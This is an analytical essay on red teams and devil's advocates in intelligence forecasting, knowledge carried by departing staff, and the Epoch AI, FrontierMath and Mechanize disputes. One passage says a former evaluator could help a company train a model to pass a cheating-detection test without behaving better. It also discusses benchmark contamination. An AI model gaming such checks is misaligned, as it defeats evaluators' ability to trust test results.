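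Team B's members had good reason to be angry about the estimates of the 1960s, which were too low, but by 1976 the agencies had begun to err in the other direction. According to Garthoff, every year from 1974 to 1986 the estimates overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces, so Team B was pushing the forecasts further in the wrong direction. An AI forecasting organisation could repeat this mistake if it had underestimated AI progress for years and then recruited only critics who had expected faster progress.

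Team B had little effect inside the agencies. Garthoff found that it encouraged the military services in their dissents and made the CIA more cautious about Soviet objectives. Later estimates of weapons that moved towards its position did so because of new evidence. The team had more influence in Washington at large. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote in 1978 that its view of Soviet aims had gone "from heresy to respectability" in about a year.

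### Was a one-sided panel a mistake?

The Senate committee approved of outside criticism but thought the choice of members had decided this panel's result in advance. It recommended that future panels include a broad range of views. Moynihan disagreed. He argued that if the aim was to learn why past estimates had gone wrong, it was reasonable to pick people who had disagreed with them.

The case for competing analysis here depends largely on whether the official side was itself one-sided. The committee found a broad range of opinion among the agencies' analysts, and Hart noted that the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than the CIA or the State Department. Wallop answered that dissenting views had for years appeared only in small footnotes. If he was right, the agencies already had the viewpoint diversity they needed, and the simpler remedy was to print the dissents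 where readers would see them.

The agencies had also weakened their internal criticism. In 1973 Colby abolished the office whose senior members reviewed draft estimates together, and replaced it with individual officers who had almost no staff. The Senate committee wanted a group of colleagues to review drafts again. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* treats Team B as one episode in this longer history of how the agencies produced estimates.

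Team B still has defenders. Pipes later gave his own account in a magazine article, *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits the team with exposing faults that still harm American assessments, including looking at each weapons programme in isolation. That is a fair point about method, but a team can identify a real flaw in somebody's reasoning and then make worse forecasts of its own.

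### The Red Cell and the bin Laden compound

The CIA has had a standing red team since just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when its director, George Tenet, set up the Red Cell to question the rest of the agency's beliefs in short papers. In 2010 WikiLeaks published two of these papers, including one on what might happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. The papers explore possibilities and rarely give probabilities, so outsiders cannot score them.

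In 2011, when American officials were debating whether Osama bin Laden lived in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, a red team put the chance at 30% or 40%. The CIA officer leading the search said 95%, most people said about 80%, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects these figures from published accounts. President Obama complained that the range of estimates gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and decided that the odds were about even.

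Morell and his colleagues had seen much the same evidence, but he was more cautious because he remembered the agencies' mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. His dissent is a good example of viewpoint diversity among people who share their information.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that Obama could have averaged the estimates. The average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%. They would have given the red team's estimate less than equal weight, because its members were told to find fault with the evidence. Friedman told WUSF (2014) that such teams are "skeptical on purpose".

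Bin Laden was in the compound. On the Brier score, where lower is better, these are the results, with the scores each forecast would have received if he had been somewhere else:

| Forecast | He was there | If he had not been |
|---|---|---|
| Obama's 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average of all four, 69% | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Average without the red team, 78% | 0.05 | 0.61 |

Leaving out the red team would have improved the forecast, but one event is not enough to establish a general rule. The better reason to discount the red team's number is that its members were not reporting what they believed. This does not make their arguments any worse. The point that a tall man in a courtyard could be anybody is as good from a red team as from a sincere doubter, although laboratory studies suggest that listeners pay less attention to it when it comes from a red team. An organisation that assigns someone to argue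 against a forecast should therefore ask that person for arguments, and ask separately for an honest probability.

Obama listened to the doubters, perhaps too much, but still ordered the raid. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out elsewhere that the raid's success does not prove it was a reasonable risk. The secret was kept until the raid was over, and the estimates later appeared in books.

### Israel's devil's advocate unit

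In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, whose military intelligence had been confident that they would not. A commission of inquiry under the judge Shimon Agranat recommended changes, and the military set up a unit to argue against accepted assessments. Its name, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for, roughly, "the opposite is more likely". By 2023 the unit had only a handful of staff, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*.

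In September 2023, Israeli intelligence believed that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, did not want a war. The head of the Israeli military's Devil's Advocate Unit disagreed. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* recounts a Channel 12 report that he sent notes to senior military and political leaders on 21 and 26 September and made his case at two meetings, the second attended by the head of military intelligence. He expected Hamas to start a confrontation soon, partly because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normalising relations. Hamas invaded southern Israel on 7 October.

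This account relies on a letter that the officer wrote in December, when he had good reason to emphasise his own foresight. But he named dates and said that the notes had gone to many people, which would have been foolish to invent. He was right about what Hamas wanted and roughly when it would act, though "confrontation" could also have meant a few days of rocket fire, and he does not seem to have predicted a mass invasion.

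The Israeli military published its own investigations in February 2025. Their main finding, The Jerusalem Post reported, was that the military, the domestic security service and the political leadership had all failed to consider that Hamas might attempt a mass invasion. Israeli intelligence had missed three occasions in 2022 and 2023 when Hamas came close to launching one. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officials noticed several warning signs that night and explained each away, mostly because similar things had happened before without consequence.

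More specific warnings came from the lower ranks. The Institute for Defense Analyses quotes an email in which a sergeant in an Israeli signals intelligence unit wrote that Hamas's plan was no longer "only on paper". A lieutenant colonel answered such warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." Israel had a copy of a Hamas invasion plan, which it called "Jericho Wall", but the chief of the military knew nothing about it, according to Ynet's *IDF Military Intelligence* (2025). The devil's advocate reached the country's leaders with a general argument, but the sergeant couldn't get detailed evidence past a middle-ranking officer.

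A devil's advocate's warning may be weak evidence of an attack, because a unit ordered to disagree produces many warnings. Nobody has published a count of the false ones. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of coming in any given month, and the unit warns before nine attacks in ten but also in a fifth of the months when nothing happens. A warning then raises the chance of an attack from 1% to only about 4%, though even that may justify posting more soldiers on the border.

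Politicians also decide which warnings matter. The article *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that the beliefs and priorities of Israel's civilian leaders explain why they did not challenge the military's view. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning*, asks whether Israel's security institutions suit their purpose and what could replace them. The CTC Sentinel (2024) expects many of the facts to stay secret for decades. It also notes that early claims that Israel had received no warning were wrong.

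### Trials of analysts' methods

Agencies have also tried to make each analyst more self-critical. After the intelligence failures over September 2001 and Iraq, a 2004 American law required agencies to use structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to stop people settling on an answer too early. The best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), developed by Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer. The analyst makes a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst adds up only the negative ratings and chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it.

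Ignoring the positive ratings can lead to odd results. Suppose explanation A receives 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, while explanation B receives 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks B higher, though four of the five pieces of evidence strongly support A. The method also has no step for considering how common each explanation is to begin with.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them new to the job, to use this method (ACH) or work as they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a prisoner belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how often its members had each of twelve characteristics, so the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. Analysts trained in ACH skipped some of its steps. The evidence that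 ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes, was mixed, and the method may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

In 2018, David Mandel and two colleagues analysed the final probabilities from the same experiment. The ACH group was slightly less accurate than the group with no method, and its probabilities were less coherent. Many analysts gave probabilities that did not add up to 100%. Subtracting the same amount from each can correct this. For example, 40%, 40%, 30% and 30% become 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% after subtracting 10 points from each. Correcting the answers in this way and then averaging them across analysts reduced the average error by 61%.

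Other trials have also been discouraging. Martha Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) used reports from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work, and still found no improvement from ACH. An older study by Paul Lehner and colleagues found that ACH reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of analysis, but not among analysts.

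Reviewers disagree about this small literature. Stephen Coulthart concluded in 2017 that ACH was effective and well supported by evidence. Welton Chang and colleagues, including Mandel and Tetlock, argued in 2018 that agencies had adopted structured techniques with very little testing, and that a procedure designed to correct one bias can push people into the opposite one. The randomised trials support Chang's side, but they are small and use artificial problems, so they don't prove that ACH does harm. Even so, an organisation with limited time would do better to collect several people's probabilities and average them.

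### What need-to-know access costs

Under the need-to-know rule, people can see a secret only if they have a security clearance and need the information for a particular task. This limits the damage any one leaker or spy can do, but it also prevents people from combining evidence. AI evaluators with several levels of confidentiality follow the same principle.

Friedman and Zeckhauser give an example in which two analysts both start from a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour this year. One learns that the country is secretly importing weapons and raises the estimate to 30%. The other learns about unannounced air force exercises and goes to 40%. A reader might assume that the truth lies somewhere between 30% and 40%, but an analyst who knew both facts would give a higher figure than either. If the two facts are independent, one can calculate it from the odds:

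(30/70) × (40/60) ÷ (5/95) ≈ 5.4

Odds of 5.4 to 1 are a probability of about 84%. The average of the two estimates is 35%, so colleagues who average their estimates because they can't share their evidence would judge a probable war unlikely. Secrecy can also cause the opposite error. If both analysts unknowingly relied on the same informant, the calculation would count the informant's evidence twice, and neither analyst would be able to tell.

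An agency can reduce the drawbacks of secrecy by sharing its conclusions more widely than its sources. In 1961 Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, a CIA spy in Moscow, was passing the agency secret Soviet military journals. Garthoff describes one estimate that used this material without referring to it, so it could go out without the codeword that would have restricted it to a few readers. Far more officials learned what Soviet generals were arguing about, at no added risk to Penkovsky. However, most of those officials had no way to judge whether the source was reliable.

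The same approach could work for a skeptic who reviews an AI evaluator's forecasts. Someone with full access could tell the skeptic how strongly a confidential result favours one conclusion over another, without describing the result. But the skeptic would still have to trust that person's judgment, which is often what is in dispute. For the most important disagreements, there may be no good substitute for giving one or two critics full access.

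### Famous cases and legal penalties

The famous cases show ways in which a red team can go wrong, but not how often it does, because people remember red teams for a disaster, a triumph or a scandal. A review that corrects an estimate rarely becomes public, and neither does a devil's advocate's warning of an attack that never comes. Coverage of the 1976 exercise has the same bias. The Senate committee thought that the two technical panels had worked best, with real give-and-take between insiders and outsiders, yet almost everything written about the exercise concerns the third panel, which quarrelled with the agencies and whose findings reached the newspapers.

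Agencies also have powers that a nonprofit lacks. American officials who reveal classified information can lose their clearance and career, or go to prison. An AI forecasting organisation can dismiss an employee or sue for breach of contract. Stealing trade secrets can be a crime, but most of what an evaluator learns isn't a trade secret. If Team B's conclusions reached the press despite the threat of prosecution, a confidentiality agreement is unlikely to stop every leak from a nonprofit.

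Even criminal penalties for revealing secrets don't stop people from acting on what they have learned, because they can do so without revealing any. While Team B was at work, some members of the advisory board were helping to found the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against arms control. In 1981 William Casey, a former board member, became head of the CIA. Pipes joined the White House staff, where he asked what the agency had done with his report.

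## How much knowledge leaves when people change jobs

Like Pipes and Casey, engineers who change jobs can keep using what they learned in their previous jobs. Economists can't observe what somebody remembers, so they look for traces of it in patents, products and employment records. These traces are good evidence that people take knowledge with them, but give only a rough idea of how much.

### Chip engineers and disk-drive start-ups

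American patents cite earlier inventions, which gives researchers a partial record of who learned from whom. In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, Almeida and Kogut (1999) followed citations to important semiconductor patents and tracked the holders of major patents as they moved between firms. In a few regions, particularly Silicon Valley, knowledge tended to stay local, and engineers who changed employers helped spread it among nearby firms. Citations are an imperfect guide, though, because firms that work on similar problems are likely both to cite each other's patents and to hire each other's staff.

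Spin-outs, companies that former employees start in the same industry, offer a more direct test. In *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (2004), Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues studied makers of computer disk drives from 1977 to 1997. Of 153 new entrants, 40 were spin-outs. Senior staff founded all of them, usually in groups of two or three.

Agarwal and colleagues measured a firm's technical level by how much data its drives could store per square inch, as a share of what the best drive of the same size could store that year. A firm with the best drive in every size it made scored 1, and the average was 0.44. Only four of the 40 spin-outs started at a lower technical level than the firm their founders had left. A third of the spin-outs whose parent firms had been early to sell a new size of drive were early themselves, compared with 7% of the others.

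Their statistical model also gives a rough estimate of how much the spin-outs inherited. When one parent scored 0.1 higher than another, its spin-out scored about 0.015 higher over its lifetime, so roughly 15% of the difference between parents reappeared in their spin-outs. Having founders from the industry at all seems to have mattered more. Spin-outs scored 0.14 higher than start-ups whose founders came from outside it, about as large as the predicted difference between spin-outs from the best and worst possible parents.

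If AI is similar, founders gain more from having worked in the field than from having worked for a particular evaluator, and a single evaluator's precautions would hold back little knowledge. But neither comparison separates what founders learned at work from the talent that got them hired.

Agarwal and colleagues also studied which firms produce spin-outs, and found that about 4% did in an average year. Their coefficients imply that a typical increase in technical level (one standard deviation) more than doubled the rate for firms that had never been early into a new market, but made almost no difference for firms that had been early into every one. The statistical evidence for this difference is borderline, but some cases from the industry's history fit it. Seagate and Miniscribe developed a 3.5-inch drive and decided not to sell it, and disaffected employees left to found Conner Peripherals.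 Quantum and Control Data kept their people by setting up subsidiaries to sell the new products.

An AI evaluator is in a similar position to Seagate. Its staff learn to build tests that could be used as training material, which the evaluator chooses not to sell. Opening a subsidiary to sell it wouldn't help, because the evaluator objects to the product itself.

Ganco (2013), in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, studied inventors in the American semiconductor industry and found that complex knowledge spreads to rival firms through job moves less easily than simpler knowledge. One reason may be that each person understands only part of a complex design. A benchmark is simpler than a chip, so one experienced person may be able to explain most of how to build it.

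### What happened when Michigan allowed noncompetes

Employers can try to keep knowledge from leaving by using noncompete agreements, which bar employees from joining or starting a competing firm, usually for a fixed period. Simply comparing states that enforce these agreements with states that don't reveals little about the agreements' effect, because the states differ in many other ways.

Michigan provided a better test when it accidentally made noncompetes enforceable in March 1985. As part of a general reform of competition law, the legislature repealed a 1905 law that had made them void. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis didn't mention noncompetes, and a Michigan lawyer told the researchers who studied the change that it was unintentional.

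*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who had been active before the repeal in Michigan or in one of ten other states that did not enforce noncompetes. It counted a move whenever an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer. After the repeal, Michigan inventors outside the car industry changed employers 19.8% less often than the comparison with the other states would predict. Mobility in Michigan levelled off rather than falling, while it kept rising in the other states.

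The repeal reduced job moves among specialists more than among others. Michigan inventors who were one standard deviation more specialised than average had a further 12.4% reduction in their rate of moving. A noncompete typically lists competitors, so a general programmer can find work in another industry, while an expert in speech recognition may not be able to. Someone whose main skill is writing tests for AI agents is more like the speech expert. Even so, going by the overall figure, about four-fifths of the expected moves still took place.

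A newer study, *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023), used every change in state noncompete law from 1991 to 2014 and found a much smaller effect. An average-sized move towards stricter enforcement reduced inventors' job changes by 3.5% (p = 0.055).

Part of the reason may be a correction that Johnson and colleagues made. Researchers who rely on patents can see a job change only if the inventor patents again, and stricter enforcement leads to fewer patents. To measure the resulting error, they simulated job changes at a constant rate of 8% a year, regardless of the law, and counted how many the patent records would show. That number still fell when enforcement became stricter. Subtracting this false effect removed about two-thirds of the apparent drop in mobility.

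The Michigan result is less exposed to this problem, because patenting there stayed close to its predicted path for about ten years after the repeal. Michigan's change was also unusually large. The same lawyer rated how easily employers there could enforce a noncompete, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (easily). The state's rating rose from 1 before the repeal to 8 just after it, then settled between 4 and 6 after judges grew tired of such cases.

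Johnson and colleagues also found that an average-sized tightening led listed companies to spend about 10% more on research and development, presumably because they were less afraid of losing the results. Patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, nevertheless fell by 16–18%. The drop was twice as large for patents that built on the work of other American firms as for the rest, which suggests that people had been taking ideas with them when they changed jobs. Someone who wants faster AI progress can take this as a reason to let staff move freely, while someone who fears it can take it as evidence that restrictions work.

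Restrictions also change where people go. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) reports that technical professionals in Michigan became more likely to switch industry after 1985, and that those who did earned less, probably because they could use less of what they knew. CBS News described a follow-up study by Marx, Fleming and others in which states that enforced noncompetes lost some of their most productive and collaborative inventors to states that didn't.

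### When it pays to let people go

A firm can also pay people to stay. In 1983 the economists Ariel Pakes and Shmuel Nitzan published a model of a firm that hires a scientist, knowing that the scientist could later use the results in a rival company. The scientist leaves only if the two companies together would earn more than the original firm would earn alone.

Two made-up cases show why. In one, the rival would sell nearly the same product, and in the other it would serve customers the firm doesn't reach.

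| Profit | Same product | Different customers |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, if the scientist stays | 100 | 100 |
| Firm, if the scientist leaves | 50 | 90 |
| Rival | 30 | 40 |
| Firm and rival together | 80 | 130 |

In the first case, competition would push down prices, and the two companies would earn less together than the firm earns alone. If the firm offers the scientist a bonus of just over 30 to stay, it keeps almost 70, more than the 50 it would earn against a rival. In the second case, the firm would have to pay 40 to keep the scientist, which would leave it with 60. It would earn 90 if it let the scientist go, and it might do better still by investing in the new company and taking a share of its 40.

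The firm can recover some of the cost of departures in advance. A scientist who expects to leave with something valuable should accept lower pay at the start, as an apprentice does. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier evidence that scientists make short-term financial sacrifices to work for firms at the technological frontier. If the saving on pay is large enough, the employer loses nothing on average when people leave. This works less well for scientists who can't afford low pay or don't want to gamble on a future company.

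A nonprofit that studies AI is closer to the second case. It doesn't sell training data, so it would lose few customers to a former employee who started a company that did. Under the model, it should let the employee leave and perhaps ask for a stake in the new company. That may be acceptable to an organisation that is neutral about AI progress, although owning part of an AI company would give it a financial interest in what it measures.

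A funder who thinks capability work is harmful also has to count the harm from the new company, which the model leaves out. If the funder treats that harm as a loss of 50, letting the scientist go is worth 90 − 50 = 40 to the funder, while paying the bonus still leaves 60, so the bonus looks worthwhile. But a nonprofit that paid staff not to start AI companies would reward them for threatening to start one. It would also bid against investors, who can usually pay more.

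The model also suggests a recruitment problem for evaluators that pay less than AI companies. Some applicants may accept the lower pay because they care about the mission, and others because they want to learn and leave, so an employer can't tell from someone's willingness to accept it which kind of applicant they are.

### Evaluators who join the companies they evaluate

An evaluator who joins a company they have evaluated may have been too kind to it beforehand, in the hope of a job, or may bring knowledge that helps it afterwards. Either problem can occur without the other, so even an evaluator who was honest until the last day can take a great deal of knowledge to the company.

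The best evidence on bias is about credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely companies are to repay their debts. Their analysts often go to work for firms they have rated. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same firms. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings, which also became less informative about the firms' credit quality. They did not inflate other firms' ratings, which makes it more likely that the prospect of the job affected their judgment and less likely that they were lenient with everyone.

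Other professions have similar problems. *It's Showtime*, a study of stock analysts' careers, cites a 2014 finding by Lourie that analysts who later joined a firm they covered had tended to set higher price targets for its shares. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Unlike the credit analysts, the examiners were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them.

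However, hoping for a better job can also make people work harder. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) found that rating analysts who left for investment banks had generally been more accurate than their colleagues, judging by how much their agency later had to correct their initial ratings. The usual worry, as the former congressman Barney Frank put it, is that nobody criticises a firm and then hopes to be hired by it. But if banks want skilled people, analysts can improve their chances of being hired by rating accurately.

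According to ProMarket's report on the study, Kempf also found that analysts favoured their future employers in their last year, but she argues that they rarely rate a future employer before they move. An analyst may therefore do better work on most ratings and worse work on one or two.

Such cases would probably be more common among AI evaluators, because there are few leading AI companies. METR's first Frontier Risk Report covered four of them, so a researcher who worked on it and then joined a leading company would quite likely have evaluated the new employer. Bias would also be harder to detect. Cornaggia and colleagues could make their comparison because several agencies rate the same company's debt, but an AI company may show its internal evidence to only one evaluator.

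Kempf's more hopeful result probably applies best to work that somebody will score. A forecaster who wants a job at an AI company has good reason to be accurate about next year's benchmark results, because the company can check the forecast. Nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 before the company makes its hiring decision, so the forecaster gains little from being accurate about that and might gain something from being agreeable.

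The knowledge people take to a new job can do harm or good. A former evaluator who knows how a test detects cheating could help an AI company train a model to pass the test without behaving any better. The same person could also help the company find real faults before release, and might do more for safety there than from outside. The number of people who leave for AI companies is therefore a poor measure of harm.

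### Seeing 2.5 months ahead

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, has tried to estimate how much AI companies' staff know that outsiders don't. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), he imagines choosing between a job at a leading AI company, with all the private information that normally comes with it, and a crystal ball that shows him everything he would learn as an outsider over the next n months. His median guess is that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if n were 2.5.

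The figure is a judgment and not a calculation. Shlegeris considered three kinds of inside knowledge:

| Kind of knowledge | What insiders know better or sooner | Importance for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work and company attitudes | How companies train a model's character, which problems come up and how managers respond | Greatest |
| Model abilities | What unreleased models can do | Secondary |
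| Algorithms and architecture | New training methods and model designs | Least |

Insiders have sometimes known what new models could do many months before outsiders. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. More recently, competition has pushed companies to release models soon after finishing them. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, but still published test results a month after it started using the model internally.

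Shlegeris thinks technical secrets matter less for safety because most of what people know about misalignment doesn't depend on the details of training. He also doubts that companies have many large secrets, since models with public weights are not far behind. He concedes that developers probably trained those models partly on the outputs of the leading ones, so the developers' methods may be further behind than the models' abilities suggest.

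Insiders also miss a lot. They learn mainly about their own company, which may not tell them about projects they don't work on, and they have to wait like everyone else for news of its competitors. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee probably knows more than half of what the company's chief executive knows and an outsider like himself doesn't.

His estimate depends on how much he already hears. He talks to AI company researchers all the time and sometimes picks up what sound like leaks, so the same job would be worth more than 2.5 months to an outsider who reads only published work. The AI company staff he asked gave a similar median, but they were people he knows, and he would like somebody to run a proper survey. Some of them said inside information had moderately changed their views on misalignment, while others said it made little difference.

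He expects the gap to shrink for a while as competition speeds up releases. It could then grow if one company uses AI to accelerate its own research and gets far enough ahead that it no longer needs to release its best models quickly. Companies may also sell more finished products, such as research assistants, which reveal less about the models inside them, though new transparency laws could have the opposite effect.

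If Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, as METR estimated in October 2026, then 2.5 months now brings as much progress as five months did at the earlier pace. Across METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, 2.5 months now equals about three to seven months at the earlier pace.

### From company insiders to forecasters

Shlegeris's 2.5-month figure doesn't measure what a departing AI forecaster takes away. Forecasters who work mostly from public data, as Epoch AI's staff do, are already on the outsider's side of the comparison and have few company secrets to take. They do have craft and strategic knowledge, but the estimate leaves this out because the crystal ball shows what an outsider would have heard, not what an outsider would have learned by doing the work. Neither critics nor defenders of the Epoch AI employees who founded Mechanize can therefore use the estimate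 to show how much of value the founders took with them.

The estimate is also about information that helps with safety. An AI company trying to catch up would rank the three kinds of knowledge differently, and might most value the training methods, which Shlegeris ranks last. A secret that gives him a few days of foresight could save a competitor a year of work.

If a well-connected outsider is only a few months behind people inside AI companies, an organisation that forecasts AI progress to 2030 from public evidence loses fairly little by staying outside them, and it can publish everything it finds. One exception is that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew before the public did that developers had been training models on too little data for their size. Shlegeris thinks this would have been useful for predicting AI progress.

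METR's researchers have seen confidential material from several competing companies, so they may be able to make comparisons that no single company's employees can. However, each company showed them only part of what it knows, and much of that will go out of date. A former METR researcher's secrets may still be harmful after 2.5 months, because that figure is an average over news that comes out within weeks, secrets that last for most of a year, and some information that outsiders never learn.

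## Epoch AI, Mechanize and the argument over hiring

Three months before some of its staff founded Mechanize, Epoch AI was defending its ties to an AI company in a dispute over FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark. Some of the same people were involved.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. Dozens of mathematicians had written problems that can take a specialist hours or days, with answers that a program can check. The best AI models solved fewer than 2% of them. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician who looked at some of the hardest problems, expected them to resist AI for at least several years. Six weeks later, on 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25% on the benchmark.

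The same day, Epoch AI revised its paper on FrontierMath to disclose OpenAI's support, which earlier versions had not mentioned. Some of the mathematicians hadn't known they were writing problems for OpenAI. In January 2025 Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to them and their solutions. The exception was a holdout set of 50 problems, still in preparation, for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, wrote that the contract had barred the organisation from disclosing the partnership until about the time of o3's launch. He thought Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

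The holdout set provides a weak check on whether OpenAI keeps to this agreement. A model that had trained on the other 250 problems and their solutions should do better on those than on the 50 in the holdout, but 50 problems are a small sample. If a model's true success rate were 25% on both sets, the standard error of its score would be about 2.7 percentage points on the 250 problems and 6.1 on the 50, so the standard error of the difference would be about 6.7. Only a gap of more than about 13 points would be clear evidence of contamination. The holdout also can't detect capability work, since training on new problems of the same kind would improve scores on both sets.

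In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. OpenAI's higher score came from an earlier version of the model that used more computation, so the gap isn't evidence of cheating.

Epoch AI sold OpenAI a way to measure its models' mathematical ability, and agreed to terms that kept the sale secret from people who might have refused to help. This knowledge reached an AI company without any employee leaving Epoch AI. Anyone who thinks capability work is harmful has at least as much reason to worry about contracts like this as about departing staff.

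### From Epoch AI to Google DeepMind

In April 2025 Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced that they had left Epoch AI to found Mechanize. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, says four people left for the new company. The founders planned to produce simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data that would let AI automate the whole economy. They wanted this to happen as soon as possible because they expected it to make people much richer. Epoch AI shared the announcement on social media and wished them luck, which some readers took as an endorsement.

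The company soon concentrated on software engineering. In its RL environments, an AI agent has to add a feature, deploy an application or fix a bug in unfamiliar code. In May 2026 Mechanize released a benchmark called GBA Eval, in which an agent has 24 hours to write an emulator for an old handheld games console from scratch. The company raised $9.1 million in April 2026 at a valuation of $500 million, according to 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). Its investors include Nat Friedman, a former head of the code-hosting site GitHub, and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe.

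In August 2026 Business Insider reported that Google was in talks with Mechanize. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) puts the deal's value at more than $1.5 billion, three times Mechanize's April valuation. *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes a plan to license some of the company's technology and hire some of its most talented employees rather than buy it outright. Under the terms 凤凰网 reported, the licence would not be exclusive and Mechanize would keep ownership of the technology, so it could presumably keep selling to Google's competitors.

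Google then completed a deal of this kind. According to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider report of 12 September, Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile shows that he has worked at Google DeepMind since August. More than a dozen Mechanize engineers reportedly moved too. Mechanize is expected to continue under a new chief executive, without its founding team. It is unclear what Google paid, because 新浪网 states that the financial terms are now public but gives only the $1.5 billion price from the earlier talks.

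The recruits work mainly on mid-training, a stage between a model's initial training on huge amounts of text and its final tuning. This is plainly capability work, and it fits badly with Barnett's 2025 description of the company as a bet that AI's main value would come from broad automation and not from "geniuses in a data center". One of Mechanize's investors had defended the company on similar grounds, saying that such geniuses worried him far more than economically useful AI. But better coding models speed up AI companies' own research, so a team that improves Google's coding models may be helping to build what worried this investor.

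In 2025 several people thought the outcry was overblown because most ambitious start-ups fail. Mechanize has clearly succeeded as a business, but it is harder to tell whether it has sped up AI as a whole. Google was behind its competitors in coding. If the new staff only help it catch up, the best models may not arrive any sooner, unless competition pushes the leaders to move faster.

### Leong's argument

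Chris Leong, an AI safety advocate, made the most developed criticism of the founders, calling the founding of Mechanize "a massive burning of the commons". He argued that forecasters and evaluators benefit from hiring people with varied views, which counters bias, and from outsiders being able to talk to them freely. Both depend on trust that staff who are less worried about AI won't use what they learn to "cash in on the AI boom in an acceleratory way". Once some of them do, he said, employers become more cautious about whom they hire, people with useful information share less of it, and donors who fear that AI could cause human extinction have less reason to fund even very good forecasting.

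He argued that a job empowers the person who gets it, so an employer should consider what that person will do afterwards. He didn't want organisations to hire only people who agreed with him, and thought it could be right to empower someone with opposing views if that person was diligent, honest, wise and responsible. He thought people should listen to the best forecasters whatever their opinions, but reconsider whom they hire and fund.

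Leong's worry about hiring depends on the view that faster AI is harmful. A donor who expects faster AI to do good could count a departure to Mechanize as a benefit. Leong's worry about free exchange doesn't depend on that view, because if people who fear AI stop talking to Epoch AI, its forecasts may get worse for everyone, whether or not their fear is justified. But Leong gave no example of anyone who had stopped talking, and the argument would apply more strongly to METR, which relies on confidential material.

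Leong also predicted that Epoch AI would probably find it harder to raise money. Some donors may have held back, but the largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), was still giving it millions of dollars eighteen months later.

Another participant in the debate raised a problem that begins before anyone leaves a forecasting organisation. People who are optimistic about AI can easily find well-paid work that depends on their staying optimistic. A forecaster who is thinking of founding an AI company has a reason to keep believing that AI is safe, and may not notice that this affects their judgement. This could make an organisation's forecasts less accurate even if no knowledge leaks. People who worry about AI have a similar problem, since some depend on donors who share the worry, though they usually have less money at stake.

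### Was there a promise to break?

An Epoch AI employee replied that Leong's attitude would lead to an intellectual bubble. The employee wrote that people will use what they learn for the purposes they think best, and that it would be bad for the AI safety community to rely only on forecasts from its own committed members. Another critic thought Epoch AI had to either accept that its staff would disagree about which work is ethical or hire only people who think AI is near and dangerous, in which case its forecasts would mostly reflect the views it had hired for.

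Others answered that many people fall between these extremes. Someone might think AI progress will be slow but still dangerous, or might put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand and consider that too high to justify speeding AI up. An organisation could get a fairly wide range of views on both speed and risk by hiring such people. It would still leave out people who think faster AI is simply good, and their errors may differ most from everyone else's.

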